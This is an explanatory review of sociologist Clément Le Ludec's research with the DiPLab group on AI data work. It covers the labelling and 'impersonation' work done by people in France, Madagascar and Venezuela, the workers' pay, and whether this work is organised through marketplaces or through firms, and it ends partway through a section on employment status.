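# Clément Le Ludec and "Where does AI come from?": the international division of AI data work

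## Le Ludec, the DiPLab group and the study of data work

Clément Le Ludec is a French sociologist who studies data work, in which people produce, label and check data for artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or do a system's job in its place. Much of his research concerns workers in Madagascar who do this work for French technology companies. It is part of a larger effort by Digital Platform Labour (DiPLab), a research group in the Paris area that has followed data work from France into Africa and Latin America. *Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025), an article in the journal *New Political Economy*, compares France, Madagascar and Venezuela and tries to explain why companies obtain data work so differently in each. Its five authors are, in order, Paola Tubaro, Antonio Casilli, Maxime Cornet, Le Ludec and Juana Torres Cierpe.

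### From digital policy to Madagascar

Before becoming a researcher, Le Ludec was a policy officer at the French digital council, a government advisory body, and specialised there in digital accessibility for people with disabilities, according to the contributor profile *Clément Le Ludec* in Internet Policy Review. Le Ludec turned to data work in 2018. In an interview with Saliou (2026), *Ne pas voir le travail de données nécessaire à l’IA nous arrange*, Le Ludec recalls joining Tubaro and Casilli that year to survey French "micro-workers", the usual name at the time for people who do small paid data tasks online.

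The survey took a year and a half, and much of it concerned whether earnings from clicking were extra money or a living. Many respondents lived on the *revenu de solidarité active*, France's minimum income benefit. Le Ludec argues that for them, 50 euros a month is more than a supplement.

According to Le Ludec, research on the English-speaking market had already shown that Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that matches clients with individual workers for single tasks, had moved much of data labelling to India. Few people had asked where the French-language work went. After getting a doctoral contract, Le Ludec decided to look in French-speaking Africa. Télécom Paris, an engineering school within Institut Polytechnique de Paris, listed Le Ludec among its doctoral candidates in sociology. The thesis dates from 2024, according to the bibliographic entry *Clément Le Ludec*. Its title translates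 as "Humans behind artificial intelligence", and its subtitle refers to the subcontracting of data work between France and Madagascar.

The 2025 article lists Le Ludec at CERSA, a research centre in administrative and political science at Université Paris-Panthéon-Assas. It is uncertain whether Le Ludec is still there in late 2026. Saliou, who interviewed Le Ludec to mark the publication of his book *Les damnés de la donnée* on 2 October 2026, introduces him as a sociologist without naming an institution.

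### What DiPLab is

DiPLab is a research group at Institut Polytechnique de Paris. Tubaro, who trained as an economist and became a sociologist, co-founded it, according to the Independent Social Research Foundation's biographical page *Professor Paola Tubaro*. In Polytechnique Insights' *AI the invisible yet very real work of data workers*, a member of the group says its research began in 2016. DiPLab was also the name of the group's early project on France, whose results the researchers presented at a Paris conference in June 2019, as Casilli records.

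Casilli coordinated a second project, which extended the research abroad. The French national research agency (ANR) funded it with 348,300 euros for 42 months from December 2019. In ANR's *The HUman Supply cHain behind smart technologies* (HUSH), Casilli planned to survey 2,000 small and medium-sized French companies about their use of micro-work and to trace the channels through which tasks leave the country. He also planned 40 to 50 interviews with workers, platform operators and intermediaries in emerging and developing countries, but the group eventually interviewed 215 people in Madagascar alone. To study demand for micro-work, the team worked with the French public investment bank and a German economic institute on several thousand French and German companies, and found that the French ones used it more.

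Public research bodies also funded the work, as did Force Ouvrière, a French trade union confederation, together with a social research institute. The union's funding may be relevant to the discussion of working conditions and labour law. The authors declare no competing interests.

### Why France, Madagascar and Venezuela

Researchers had studied data work in English since about 2010, mostly through Mechanical Turk, where three quarters of the workers live in the United States. Tubaro and colleagues started in France in 2018–19 to see what data work looked like elsewhere. They expected its supply to follow linguistic lines, at least partly, because voice recognition, automated translation and text generation all need people who know the language in question.

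The French fieldwork showed that many French technology companies were looking for workers both at home and in low-income, mostly French-speaking countries with old commercial and cultural ties to France, so the group extended its research to Madagascar in 2020–22. The island is a former French colony where 26% of the population speak French, often as a second language. It already had a computing services industry that could do the work. The industry's exports grew by 65% between 2005 and 2019, and in 2018 they were worth 73 million dollars, the second-highest total in French-speaking Africa. Madagascar's free-zone regime also favoured foreign investors. The group compared Madagascar with Egypt, which has a larger computing sector that exports less, few French speakers, and clients in both Europe and Asia.

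Over the same years the group also worked in Spanish, another widely used language. Spain offered a European comparison with France, and Venezuela became the main case in Latin America, with 16 other countries in the region as background. Language explains this choice less well than it explains the choice of Madagascar. Venezuelans turned to online data work in large numbers because their economy collapsed in the mid-2010s and the platforms paid in hard currency. Much of what they do there, such as solving the picture puzzles that websites use to block bots, needs little Spanish. The authors are therefore right to say that language only "partly" explains their choice of countries. Still, studying these countries reveals routes that a study of Mechanical Turk would miss. In *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter by largely the same team, Casilli,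 Tubaro and colleagues (2024) also stress the importance of less-researched, non-English-speaking countries for understanding AI production worldwide.

### Three functions of data work

The best-known product of data work is ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled images. The project recruited and paid more than 50,000 people through Mechanical Turk to label the images by hand. In 2012, researchers used ImageNet to demonstrate the value of deep learning, the technique behind most present-day AI.

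Labelling pictures is one task among many. Tubaro, Casilli and Coville, in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (2020), sorted data work by the point at which an AI system needs it, and the 2025 article keeps their typology:

- **AI preparation** is generating or labelling the data that train a model. One person reads sentences aloud so that a voice assistant has speech to learn from, and another transcribes the recording and notes the speaker's tone, age and gender.
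- **AI verification** is checking the outputs of a system already in use. A worker looks through a search engine's results and judges whether they match what the user asked for.
- **AI impersonation** occurs when humans do, wholly or partly, what the seller presents as automatic. A shop installs cameras that supposedly detect shoplifters by themselves, while a person watching the video raises the alarm.

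In practice, these kinds of work overlap. Impersonation is sometimes fraud, but Tubaro and colleagues point out that it can also be the first step in building a machine-learning system or a way of repairing one that fails. A worker who stands in for the software with customers may also be producing the examples that engineers will use to train it, so the same work can be both impersonation and preparation.

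"Where does AI come from?" bases its argument on two properties that all of this work shares. The first is that data work sits at the lower end of AI production. Its tasks are typically short, simple and repetitive, and even the longer and more complex ones that have appeared in recent years add limited value. The second is that data work is an intermediate input. Companies buy labelled pictures to build AI systems, so the way the labelling is organised depends largely on the strategy of the firm that needs the labels, usually a technology company. This lead firm buys the data work, sets its standards and sells the resulting AI system.

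### Outsourcing and offshoring

Lead firms usually outsource data work, meaning they buy it from outside the company, at home or abroad. Offshoring means having the work done in another country, usually at lower cost. Public debate tends to treat the two as the same because they often coincide, as when a French company hires a supplier in Antananarivo, the capital of Madagascar.

France is a fairly clear example of outsourcing without offshoring. The group recruited most of its French participants on a platform that accepts only residents of France and whose clients are mostly French. The workers are outside the companies that use their labour, but they live in the same country and face the same cost of living as those companies' employees.

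The reverse, offshoring without outsourcing, is hard to find in the group's material. A multinational that opened its own labelling office in a cheaper country would fit, since it would not be buying the work from another company. Tubaro and colleagues mention earlier research that found some data-work firms were subsidiaries of multinationals or specialised offices inside them. These come close if the parent company uses the data itself, but if they sell to other companies, those clients are outsourcing. Tubaro and colleagues describe their own cases as outsourcing, so the article is more informative about the effects of adding distance to outsourcing than about the effects of distance alone.

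### The 2025 article: question and evidence

"Where does AI come from?" examines how organisation and geography shape the AI supply chain, the sequence of companies, intermediaries and workers that produce an AI system. Some lead firms find individual workers through a marketplace website, while others go to a company that hires, trains and supervises a team. The paper asks whether preparation, verification and impersonation call for different arrangements, and how the arrangement and the worker's location together affect pay, job security and working conditions.

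They collected their evidence with different tools in each place.

| Setting | Questionnaires | Interviews | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 908 | 92, with data workers, technology companies and data service providers | none reported |
| Madagascar | 294 | 215 people, 180 of them workers | four data companies in Antananarivo |
| Egypt | none | managers of three data-work companies | none reported |
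| Spain and Latin America | 2,428 | 58 of the workers who answered the questionnaire | none reported |

Much of the unevenness has practical causes. Spanish-speaking data workers are easy to reach online, so the researchers surveyed them through two large international platforms and interviewed them by video. Researchers need to visit companies that have physical offices, so the group did most of its Madagascar research in person after a preliminary online phase. In Egypt, the group did less fieldwork than planned because of Covid-19 restrictions.

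The evidence is therefore uneven. Two thirds of the questionnaires come from the Spanish-language survey, while well over half of the interviews took place in Madagascar. The authors know much more about the inside of a Malagasy data company than about any Venezuelan household, but they have far better figures on Spanish-speaking platform workers than on Malagasy employees. Venezuela is one of the three main cases, but the size of its sample is unknown because the authors give only a combined total for Spain and all of Latin America.

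Tubaro and colleagues call their method a "collective" case study, a term they take from the methodologist Robert Stake. In each setting, they use the available sources to examine the part of the problem that is most visible there, and check questionnaires, interviews and observations against one another. They then compare the cases to build a wider picture. They chose widely different settings to show that data work is a global phenomenon. The method is sensible for a subject about which little was known, because it lets researchers investigate arrangements they did not expect.

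The authors acknowledge that using different research instruments in different places rules out strict comparison between countries, and that a case study is poorly suited to testing causal claims. The workers' employment also differed. Most of the French respondents worked from home through a platform, whereas the Malagasy workers typically had contracts with local firms and colleagues in the same room. If the Malagasy workers felt less isolated, the cause could be the country or the form of employment, and the design can't separate the two. The study also can't be used to estimate what share of the world's data work takes place in each country, because the researchers sampled particular platforms and firms rather than the whole market. The fieldwork ended in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and the authors describe the arrangements they found as a snapshot that may not last.

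The article doesn't specify what each of its five authors contributed, though Tubaro is the corresponding author. Le Ludec's contribution is easiest to trace in the material on Madagascar, which was also the subject of Le Ludec's thesis. *The problem with annotation* (Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli, 2023), an earlier study with Le Ludec as first author, covers two French start-ups and the Malagasy workers they rely on. The 2025 article cites that study for the shop cameras, the article's most striking example of impersonation.

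## AI impersonation: two supply chains from France to Madagascar

The 2023 study that describes the shoplifting cameras appeared in the journal *Big Data & Society*. Le Ludec and colleagues interviewed 26 data workers and eight employees of French start-ups. They also did secondary research on two products, a canteen checkout terminal and an algorithm meant to detect shoplifters. They used the interviews and research to reconstruct how commercial AI passes between French engineers, Malagasy workers and the customer. They gave both start-ups invented names and called the shoplifting system AIView.

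The researchers did all 34 interviews remotely, in 2021 and early 2022, so they relied on people's descriptions of the work. A start-up paid the interviewees' compensation. A worker whose job depends on a French client may not want to criticise that client in an interview the client's side has paid for. If so, the study probably understates the complaints. But its account of the cameras is unflattering to the start-ups, so the payment doesn't seem to have protected them much.

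### The canteen checkout

A canteen checkout has to recognise the dishes on a tray and work out the bill. Before software can do this, somebody has to turn the job into a problem that a model can learn, with a fixed list of categories and a rule for doubtful cases, such as whether a side dish on the same plate is a separate item. Le Ludec and colleagues call this kind of work "problematisation" and treat it, along with labelling, as a necessary part of making AI.

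The start-up's answers go into an annotation guide for the workers in Antananarivo. Some of them may never have seen a French canteen menu, so the guide has to explain what a French diner would take for granted. The workers label the images, the labels are checked, and engineers can then use the results to train the model. Once the terminal is in a canteen, it still makes mistakes, which the diners correct.

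Most of this work is preparation. The labelling is finished before diners arrive with their trays, so the terminal can serve them whether or not the labellers are working that day. The corrections diners make are verification, unusual only because unpaid customers do it, whereas a search engine company would hire data workers. Nobody in Madagascar stands in for the machine at any point. If the Malagasy company closed for a week, the terminal would still produce bills, though it would presumably get worse as the menu changed.

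### The shoplifting cameras

AIView's workers watch clips of six to eight seconds from cameras in French shops. They have to decide within a minute whether a clip shows a theft, because the thief may soon leave. When they think they have seen a theft, the shop's staff receive an alert.

This work involves night and weekend shifts because it has to follow French shopping hours. Madagascar is one or two hours ahead of France, depending on the season, so a shop that closes at nine in the evening needs somebody in Antananarivo until ten or eleven. The workers who label canteen food can do so whenever their employer likes, but the shop's cameras are of little use unless someone is watching them. If the study is right, the alerts would stop if these workers stayed at home for a day.

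Whether this is impersonation depends on what the software has done before the worker sees the clip. The timing alone doesn't settle it, because a person can also verify a system's outputs in real time. If the algorithm picks out a suspicious gesture, such as a hand going into a coat, and the worker throws out the false alarms, the worker is verifying a judgement the software has made, perhaps badly. But if the algorithm only detects that a person is in the picture, the worker is the first to judge whether a theft is taking place, which is the job the shop bought the software to do.

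In 2023, Le Ludec and colleagues suspected that the algorithm did no more than detect human figures, but they could not confirm it. Their interviews covered the clips, the deadline and the shifts. Tubaro and colleagues were much firmer in 2025, calling the case "egregious" and writing that workers on the outskirts of Antananarivo did the detection by hand. The group had visited data companies in the city in the meantime and may have learned more there, but the 2025 article adds no evidence about the software beyond the original suspicion.

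The cautious version is therefore more reliable. The workers decided whether a clip showed a theft, so that part of the detection was manual. But the software may still have helped. Picking out the few seconds in which someone walks past a shelf would spare the workers many hours of watching empty aisles, and may allow a small team to cover many shops.

Tubaro and colleagues are more careful about a similar case in Egypt, where the owner of a data company told them that workers in a suburban Cairo office check the feeds of Chinese face-recognition cameras. The researchers could not establish whether this was impersonation and left the question open. The evidence on AIView is better because it comes partly from workers, but it has the same gap, since someone who watches a feed may not know what happened to it before it reached the screen.

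### Who knows that a person is there

*Who makes the images legible?* (2025), which Le Ludec wrote with Cornet for the French journal *Réseaux*, returns to AIView and compares it with AICity, a system for watching public spaces. The article emphasizes cooperation between people and software. Annotators supply the models with data sets that simplify reality, and video operators interpret what the models produce. Together, they adapt the system in real time to situations too complicated for it. The article concludes that automatic surveillance "always" relies on human mediators, which fits both systems but is a broad claim to base on two cases.

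Some of this human work is done openly. Obvia (2026), a Quebec observatory on the social effects of AI, quotes the article's definition of augmented video surveillance as a system that adds AI models to existing cameras and gives a security guard, police officer or video operator an interface for verifying the analysis. A shop that buys such a system knows about the guard at the screen, but it cannot see what the worker in Antananarivo, earlier in the chain, contributes to the result. Concealment matters here as much as the task does, because the same worker judging the same clips would be part of an ordinary remote surveillance service if the seller described the product that way.

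Buyers also can't easily tell by testing the product how much of the work people are doing. A shop manager can count how many alerts were right and how many thefts the system missed, but those figures measure the software and the workers together, so a high score could come from excellent software or from attentive workers.

This gives some practical support to an argument in *Who Decides When Artificial Intelligence Works?* (Wirth, Le Ludec and colleagues, 2025). Drawing on research at three sites of AI development, the article finds that evaluation goes on throughout production, although people often discuss it as a single process before a model's release, and that each stage of the supply chain has its own ways of evaluating. At the canteen checkout, the people who check the labels want to know whether the labels follow the guide, while the diner wants to know whether the bill is right,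 and a terminal could pass one test and fail the other. Finding out how much AIView's algorithm can do alone would require a test at an intermediate stage, between the camera and the worker. Wirth and colleagues argue for a broader understanding of evaluation in general, but impersonation is a case where examining the finished product could fail to reveal that people do some of the work.

### What the work pays

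The 2023 study reports pay of $0.41 to $1.70 an hour, but also gives a range of $50 to $200. The second range is close to the group's other figures only if it is monthly pay. At forty hours a week, that would be $0.29 to $1.15 an hour, which is lower than the first range. The two would match if people worked about 28 hours a week, but that is a strange assumption for full-time employees.

The larger survey that followed provides better figures. In The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, Le Ludec and Cornet reported on 296 questionnaires from data workers in Madagascar and interviews with 147 workers, managers and directors at ten companies. Most of the workers earned between 96 and 126 euros a month. The table converts all three ranges, assuming a forty-hour week, or about 173 hours a month.

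| Figure as stated | Per hour | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 study, hourly range | $0.41 to $1.70 | $71 to $295 |
| 2023 study, second range, read as monthly | $0.29 to $1.15 | $50 to $200 |
| Later survey | €0.55 to €0.73 | €96 to €126 |

The survey's range is narrower because it covers what most people earned, not the extremes. It falls within both of the earlier ranges, whichever of them is wrong, so a reasonable estimate for an ordinary worker is somewhat over half a euro an hour, not the top rate of $1.70.

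Even this income is unsteady. Casilli and colleagues found that around half of the pay is a performance bonus, so a worker on 110 euros might be sure of only about 55. Tubaro and colleagues add that companies often pay late and that wages have not kept up with inflation. Team supervisors, who also tend to be Malagasy and live in the country, take home eight to ten times as much as the workers, or very roughly 800 to 1,250 euros a month.

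The group's publications differ on how low this pay is by local standards. The article in The Conversation describes it as tiny "even by Malagasy standards". Casilli and colleagues report that most of these workers earn more than they would in the informal sector and have better social protection, while Tubaro and colleagues describe the pay as comparable to that of other jobs in the local outsourcing industry. The last two accounts come from the same fieldwork and are more specific, so they are more convincing. But interviewees still complained that the pay was low for the cost of living in the capital, above all for young families, and that they could not save.

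These wages are a small expense for the French companies. Annotation made up 1% to 5% of project costs in the 2023 study. At the upper figure, doubling the contractor's pay for labelling would raise a project's cost by 5%. Doubling only the workers' wages would add less, because the contractor's fee also covers offices, computers and managers. The low price of labour in Madagascar is therefore unlikely to decide whether a product like the canteen checkout is affordable. It could matter more for AIView, because paying people to watch clips is a continuing expense that grows with every new shop, whereas a set of pictures can be labelled once and used for years.

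### Moving service work or automating it

From these two products, Le Ludec and colleagues concluded that commercial AI moves service work to the Global South rather than displacing employment through automation, and so "lengthens the externalisation chain". A shop might employ a guard itself or hire one through a security company. AIView adds a start-up in France, which uses a contractor in Antananarivo with a room full of people watching clips. Public debate concentrates on the jobs that AI might destroy once it is in use, and pays little attention to the labour that goes into making it.

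This is a persuasive description of AIView. Someone still has to watch the customers and decide who is stealing, and that person now works in Madagascar for much less than a French guard would earn. It is less clear that the job has moved. In many shops, nobody watches the cameras for most of the day, and staff check the recordings only after something has gone missing. AIView would have created new work in such a shop. If a shop let a guard go after installing the system, a French job would have disappeared and a Malagasy one would have replaced part of it. Telling these cases apart would require counting guards before and after installation, but the study did not measure employment.

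The canteen fits the conclusion less well. Some of the cashier's work has moved to the people who label the pictures and some to the diners who correct the bill, but the machine does the rest, recognising the dishes on thousands of trays a day. The labelling work doesn't grow in proportion to the number of transactions. This is automation in the ordinary sense, even though it depends on human labour in Madagascar. A canteen with four tills could end up with one cashier, while a few people spent part of their time labelling, and the total number of jobs would fall.

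There is some evidence that other French AI companies use similar supply chains. Before going to Madagascar, the group interviewed 30 founders and employees at 22 Paris companies and found that most of the companies' data work went to Malagasy contractors, according to The Conversation. The Pulitzer Center's *Workplace Surveillance* (2025) describes a journalist's investigation that began with a list of 771 French AI start-ups. Drawing on Le Ludec and Cornet's research, the journalist traced the production of many French AI companies to Madagascar and interviewed people who worked there. The investigation supports the link between Paris and Antananarivo, although it started from the researchers' own findings. It does not show how often Malagasy workers stand in for the software or how many French jobs have been lost.

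By 2025 the group had softened its position. Tubaro and colleagues write that the economic effects of large-scale AI use, particularly the destruction of jobs, "remain to be established". They maintain that making AI already widens the inequality between labour and capital, a claim to which their evidence is much better suited.

The fieldwork also predates ChatGPT, and each start-up sold a system built for one task. In 2026 much of commercial AI consists of general-purpose models that write text and software, and no worker in another country approves each answer before the user sees it. People still produce and check data for these models. But a model that takes a great deal of labour to build can still replace more labour than it took, so the existence of data workers doesn't show that AI leaves employment intact. Present evidence supports the 2023 conclusion for products like AIView, but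 not for commercial AI as a whole.

It may be possible to automate data work itself. FES, a German political foundation, describes how the industry now promises to solve the labour problems of annotation by using less labour. Sama, a data-work company, has launched tools for labelling in bulk that are supposed to cut human effort by 80%. FES treats this as an industry narrative, and Sama's claim does not show what will happen to its staff. If the figure were right, companies would have to order five times as many labels to keep the same number of people at work. Le Ludec does not think the workers have become unnecessary. The interview with Saliou in October 2026 takes its headline from his remark that it suits us not to see the data work that AI needs.

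## Marketplace or firm: how data work is organised in France, Madagascar and Venezuela

Tubaro and colleagues argue in the 2025 article that a lead firm's choice between a marketplace platform and a firm-like provider with its own trained team depends largely on the kind of data work it is buying. That choice affects how steady the workers' income is and whether they have anyone to learn from.

### Two kinds of commercial tie

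The article takes its main distinction from Uzzi's (1996) *The Sources and Consequences of Embeddedness for the Economic Performance of Organizations*, which draws on interviews with managers and staff at 23 New York clothing firms. The interviewees sorted their business relations into two kinds. One kind, the arm's-length tie, is limited to the transaction, with no prior or lasting connection. Buyer and seller discuss little besides price and quality, and one interviewee called such ties "one-shot deals".

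An embedded tie rests on lasting contact, trust and shared information, which let the partners solve problems together. A factory that has sewn a manufacturer's clothes for years will notice when a rushed pattern is wrong and work the fabric to get the intended look, while a new factory would sew the pattern as received. If the fabric is faulty, a trusted partner may make a short jacket out of it instead of refusing to pay. Uzzi found that firms in such networks were more likely to survive, but the effect reversed past a threshold. A firm that deals only with close partners can miss opportunities elsewhere, so it has reason to keep both kinds of tie.

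Uzzi wrote about embeddedness among companies. To apply the idea to workers, Tubaro and colleagues use a later definition that combines vertical ties, between workers and employers, with horizontal ties among workers. They expect embedded workers to have better information, clearer rules and a more predictable flow of work.

They predict that lead firms will use marketplaces for preparation and firm-like providers for verification and impersonation. Through a marketplace platform, a lead firm can recruit many people quickly and owes them nothing when demand falls, but it can't easily supervise them or trust them with secrets. That arrangement suits preparation, especially the generation of raw data, where volume matters more than precision. Verification and impersonation suit firm-like providers because these tasks are usually smaller in scale and have to meet higher standards. Impersonation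 also requires discretion, since a customer who learned about the workers might think the product was a fraud.

### France: working alone for extra income

FouleFactory (later Yappers), the platform that supplied most of the French participants, began as a French version of Mechanical Turk and then moved towards managing the work for its clients. Its workers recorded their voices, removed identifying details from CVs and tagged objects in pictures. Most of these tasks are preparation, as predicted.

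Slightly over two thirds of the French workers had another job. They rarely did data work full time, because the pay was too low and irregular for the French cost of living. But the people earning this extra income were often short of money. Casilli and colleagues found that more than one in five lived below the poverty line, and that many were women with children whose part-time jobs paid too little.

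Nearly all of them worked from home, often without any contact with other workers, the client or the intermediary. Casilli and colleagues compared four countries and found that workers in France were the most isolated and the least likely to help each other through online groups. Tubaro and colleagues think low pay is part of the reason, since people who earn so little see no point in spending time learning from others or organising.

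### Madagascar: employees of small contractors

Home internet connections are expensive in Madagascar, so fewer people work alone through marketplaces. Instead, small and medium-sized companies employ workers, often in offices with computers and an internet connection, to fill large or confidential orders, mainly from French clients. Such companies have served foreign businesses since the 1990s, for instance as call centres, and have since added data work.

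Their employees have contracts and see colleagues and managers every day. A contractor that negotiates a large order has some bargaining power, and projects can last up to a few years. Pay is therefore steadier than on a marketplace, though it is still often late.

The group's publications differ on how secure these jobs are. Tubaro and colleagues write that contracts are often short because foreign demand fluctuates, whereas The Conversation article by Le Ludec and Cornet describes workers in the formal economy as generally permanent. Both accounts draw on the same fieldwork. The difference matters because the 2025 article presents job security as one of the main advantages of firm-like providers. Even a permanent contract may provide little security if the employer depends on the next French order.

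Casilli and colleagues add that French clients keep tight control of production and leave few middle-management posts to local people. They call the workers "quasi-employees" of companies that have none of an employer's obligations under French law. In the clothing trade Uzzi studied, a firm might give a trusted partner work just to keep the partner's machines busy. The Malagasy contractors have long-standing contact with their clients and receive detailed instructions from them, as in an embedded tie, but there is little sign that the clients share the risk when orders fall.

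Some Malagasy businesses are informal. A worker with a good reputation on an international marketplace wins more tasks than one person can do and passes them on to relatives and friends, who work in a living room or a cybercafe without being employees.

### Venezuela: the cheapest tasks on the market

Venezuela had almost no outsourcing industry. Computing services made up 0.02% of its exports between 2005 and 2010, so when the currency collapsed, people went directly to international platforms. Platform work was the main source of income for three quarters of the Venezuelans Casilli and colleagues surveyed. Power cuts, slow connections and old computers kept them from more demanding tasks. Many were left with "clickfarm" work, such as liking and reviewing online content, or with solving captchas, the puzzles websites use to block bots.

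Captchas usually paid $0.50 to $1.50 per thousand. Tubaro and colleagues give no hourly wage, but one can be estimated from the time a captcha takes. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, timed 1,400 people, mostly in the United States, who took 12.5 seconds on average to read distorted text. Someone working at that speed without a pause would solve 288 an hour, or a thousand in about three and a half hours. Times for image puzzles vary more. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a study of Google's reCAPTCHA in everyday use, measured 10.3 seconds on average, while Searles and colleagues found times of up to 26 seconds for the same service. People who solve captchas for a living are probably faster than ordinary users, so the table also includes an assumed speed of five seconds.

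| Seconds per captcha | Captchas per hour | Hourly pay at $0.50 per thousand | Hourly pay at $1.50 per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (assumed, practised worker) | 720 | $0.36 | $1.08 |
| 10.3 (image puzzle) | 350 | $0.17 | $0.52 |
| 12.5 (distorted text) | 288 | $0.14 | $0.43 |
| 26 (slow image puzzle) | 138 | $0.07 | $0.21 |

A reasonable central estimate of Venezuelan workers' earnings is 14 to 43 US cents an hour. Malagasy employees earned roughly 60 cents an hour. To match that at a dollar per thousand captchas, a Venezuelan would have to solve one every six seconds.

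The estimate also assumes that workers always have captchas to solve and are paid for every answer. *Venezuelan microworkers in the shadows of production and the public sphere* (Torres, 2024) describes people who spend more than 12 to 15 hours a day, seven days a week, waiting for jobs to appear. Clients can refuse finished work, which costs the worker the pay and some of their rating, or even their account. If workers spent half of the working day waiting, the central estimate would fall to between 7 and 22 cents.

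These rates help explain why people accept tasks they dislike. A set of selfies for a face-recognition dataset paid $3 to $5, and the workers worried about what else might be done with their faces. Earning the same $3 from captchas, at 12.5 seconds each, would take 7 to 21 hours. Captcha work may also be disappearing. Searles and colleagues list software that reads distorted text in under a second and more accurately than people.

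At the time of the group's interviews, one platform was limiting Venezuelans to 10% of the tasks in its international projects because it wanted a more diverse workforce and considered Venezuelan work unsatisfactory. Tubaro and colleagues blame any problems with quality on unreliable electricity, poor internet connections and poor computers. The quota was temporary, but it pushed out people who could not submit their work before the 10% was used up.

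Such a quota hurts Venezuelan workers more when more of them compete for their share of tasks. In *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*, Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) cite research showing that Venezuelans made up nearly 75% of the workforce on some platforms. The proportion may have been lower on the platform with the quota, but if three quarters of a platform's workers had to share a tenth of its tasks, each would get on average one task for every 27 that went to a worker from another country.

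One platform offered Venezuelans training and minimum hourly wages, which are more typical of a firm than of a marketplace. *How do platforms pay data workers?*, by Posada, Quijano and Tubaro, examines this experiment, Remotasks Plus Venezuela, which a subsidiary of the US company Scale AI ran between March 2020 and April 2021.

Venezuelans also helped one another. Family members, neighbours and members of Facebook, WhatsApp and Telegram groups exchanged advice on which tasks to take and what clients wanted. They wrote scripts to get around the quota and used virtual private networks to hide their location, although they could lose their accounts if caught. Torres Cierpe and Tubaro call this "networked agency" in *Uninvited Protagonists* (2025).

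The marketplace can't be the whole reason French workers are isolated, because Venezuelans found tasks in much the same way and were the least isolated of the Latin American workers. People who live on data work have more reason to look for advice than people who do it for a few hours a week. Venezuelans had strong horizontal ties but very weak vertical ones, so they are hard to place on a single scale of embeddedness. Their mutual help made the work easier to find and do but gave them little power over the platforms. Even reporting a technical bug was so laborious that some gave up.

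### Deep labour

Many arrangements fall between marketplace and firm. One French worker checked whether a voice assistant had understood its users. The lead firm, in the United States, used a Chinese platform, which advertised the job on a Japanese website and left recruitment to a Spanish subcontractor. A contractor in Italy managed the worker from day to day.

Tubaro and colleagues call such layered arrangements "deep labour", by analogy with deep learning, in which data pass through many layers of a neural network. The intermediaries don't formally employ the worker, but they provide training, monitoring and support that an open marketplace would not. The lead firm gets closer supervision without hiring anyone. It must be hard for the worker to know which of the five companies to ask about a missing payment.

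"Where does AI come from?" describes something similar in Venezuela, where workers use online payment companies, individual brokers or the black market to turn their earnings into local currency. Calling this deep labour seems to stretch the term, because a currency broker only takes a fee from money the worker has already earned, whereas the Italian contractor organised the French worker's job. Both cases have many layers of intermediaries, but only the French one brings the worker any of the support that is supposed to distinguish deep labour from a marketplace.

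### Distance and embeddedness

Tubaro and colleagues place their three main cases on two axes, embeddedness and distance from the lead firms. They also treat distance as a proxy for differences in institutions, culture and language.

| | Near the lead firms | Distant from the lead firms |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly arm's-length ties | France | Venezuela |
| Mostly embedded ties | no main case | Madagascar |

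Workers who live near the lead firms can get better-paid tasks and have other jobs to fall back on, so they depend less on data work. Embedded workers have steadier pay. Venezuelans have neither advantage, which fits the view in "Where does AI come from?" that the gap in power between workers and clients is widest in Venezuela.

None of the main cases is both near and embedded, as a French company that employed people in France to label data for French clients would be. FouleFactory's move towards managed services was a step in that direction. Without such a case, it is hard to know how much a firm-like provider would improve data work in a rich country. French workers might gain the colleagues and regular hours they lack, or they might prefer to fit the tasks around another job. French labour costs may make such companies rare, but the group didn't survey the market systematically enough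 to establish that.

### Does the task decide the arrangement?

The evidence from Madagascar supports only part of the prediction. The researchers found verification only in formal companies, as expected, but they found impersonation in both formal and informal ones. They argue that impersonation needs firm-like providers, which give workers more secure contracts in return for discretion. The finding from informal companies doesn't fit this explanation well, because people working in a friend's living room have no such contract.

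They may also keep quiet because relatives trust one another more than colleagues do. Or the French client may never have chosen to send the work to a household. According to The Conversation, formal companies in Madagascar subcontract to informal businesses when they are short of staff. A client could have a close relationship with a contractor in Antananarivo and know nothing about the people the contractor passes the work to. The article doesn't report how impersonation reached the informal businesses, so both explanations are guesses.

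It is also hard to rule out impersonation on marketplaces. Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) noted in their French study that workers don't always know what their tasks are for, and that AI companies are often unwilling or unable to disclose that they use people. Someone who labels a single image on a marketplace can't tell whether the label will train a model or go straight to a customer as a model's output. An employee who watches the same client's cameras every night has a much better chance of working this out, so researchers who rely on interviews are more likely to discover impersonation in firms.

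Preparation occurred in all three countries and in every kind of arrangement. Tubaro and colleagues take this as evidence that arm's-length ties are sufficient for it, but it also means that we can't tell much about who will do a task from the fact that it is preparation. Malagasy companies updated maps for military purposes, which is preparation but requires access to sensitive data. Confidentiality explains this case better than the threefold typology does. Tubaro and colleagues mention confidentiality, but their argument would be stronger if they gave it more weight than the function of the task.

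A more serious difficulty is that local conditions could produce much of the same pattern. Madagascar has expensive home internet and an established outsourcing industry, so data work there would probably go through companies whatever the task. Venezuelans had internet access cheap enough to work from home, and few local contractors to hire them. Lead firms may then take their confidential work to Madagascar because the right companies already exist there. The nature of the task would still influence which country gets the work, more than how people there organise it.

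Comparing different tasks within one country would help to separate these explanations, and Egypt may be a good place to do it. The 2025 article drew only on interviews with managers of three companies for its account of Egyptian data work, which it treated as firm-like. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), a survey of workers, gives a more varied picture. The platform that most respondents had used was Microsoft's Universal Human Relevance System (385 respondents), where people judge things like the relevance of results. Workers reach it through outside vendors that handle registration, payment and support, an arrangement close to deep labour. Many had also used Upwork and Microworkers, where clients find individual workers. The earlier picture of Egypt therefore partly reflected whom the researchers had been able to interview, and the same could be true of Madagascar.

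### Employment status or exclusion from the lead firm

The article's second claim is about why data workers are badly off under all these arrangements. Much of the earlier literature attributed this to their employment status. Marketplace platforms treat workers as independent businesses, which deprives them of a minimum wage, paid leave and social insurance. On this view, data workers are like delivery riders, and the remedy is to reclassify them as employees.

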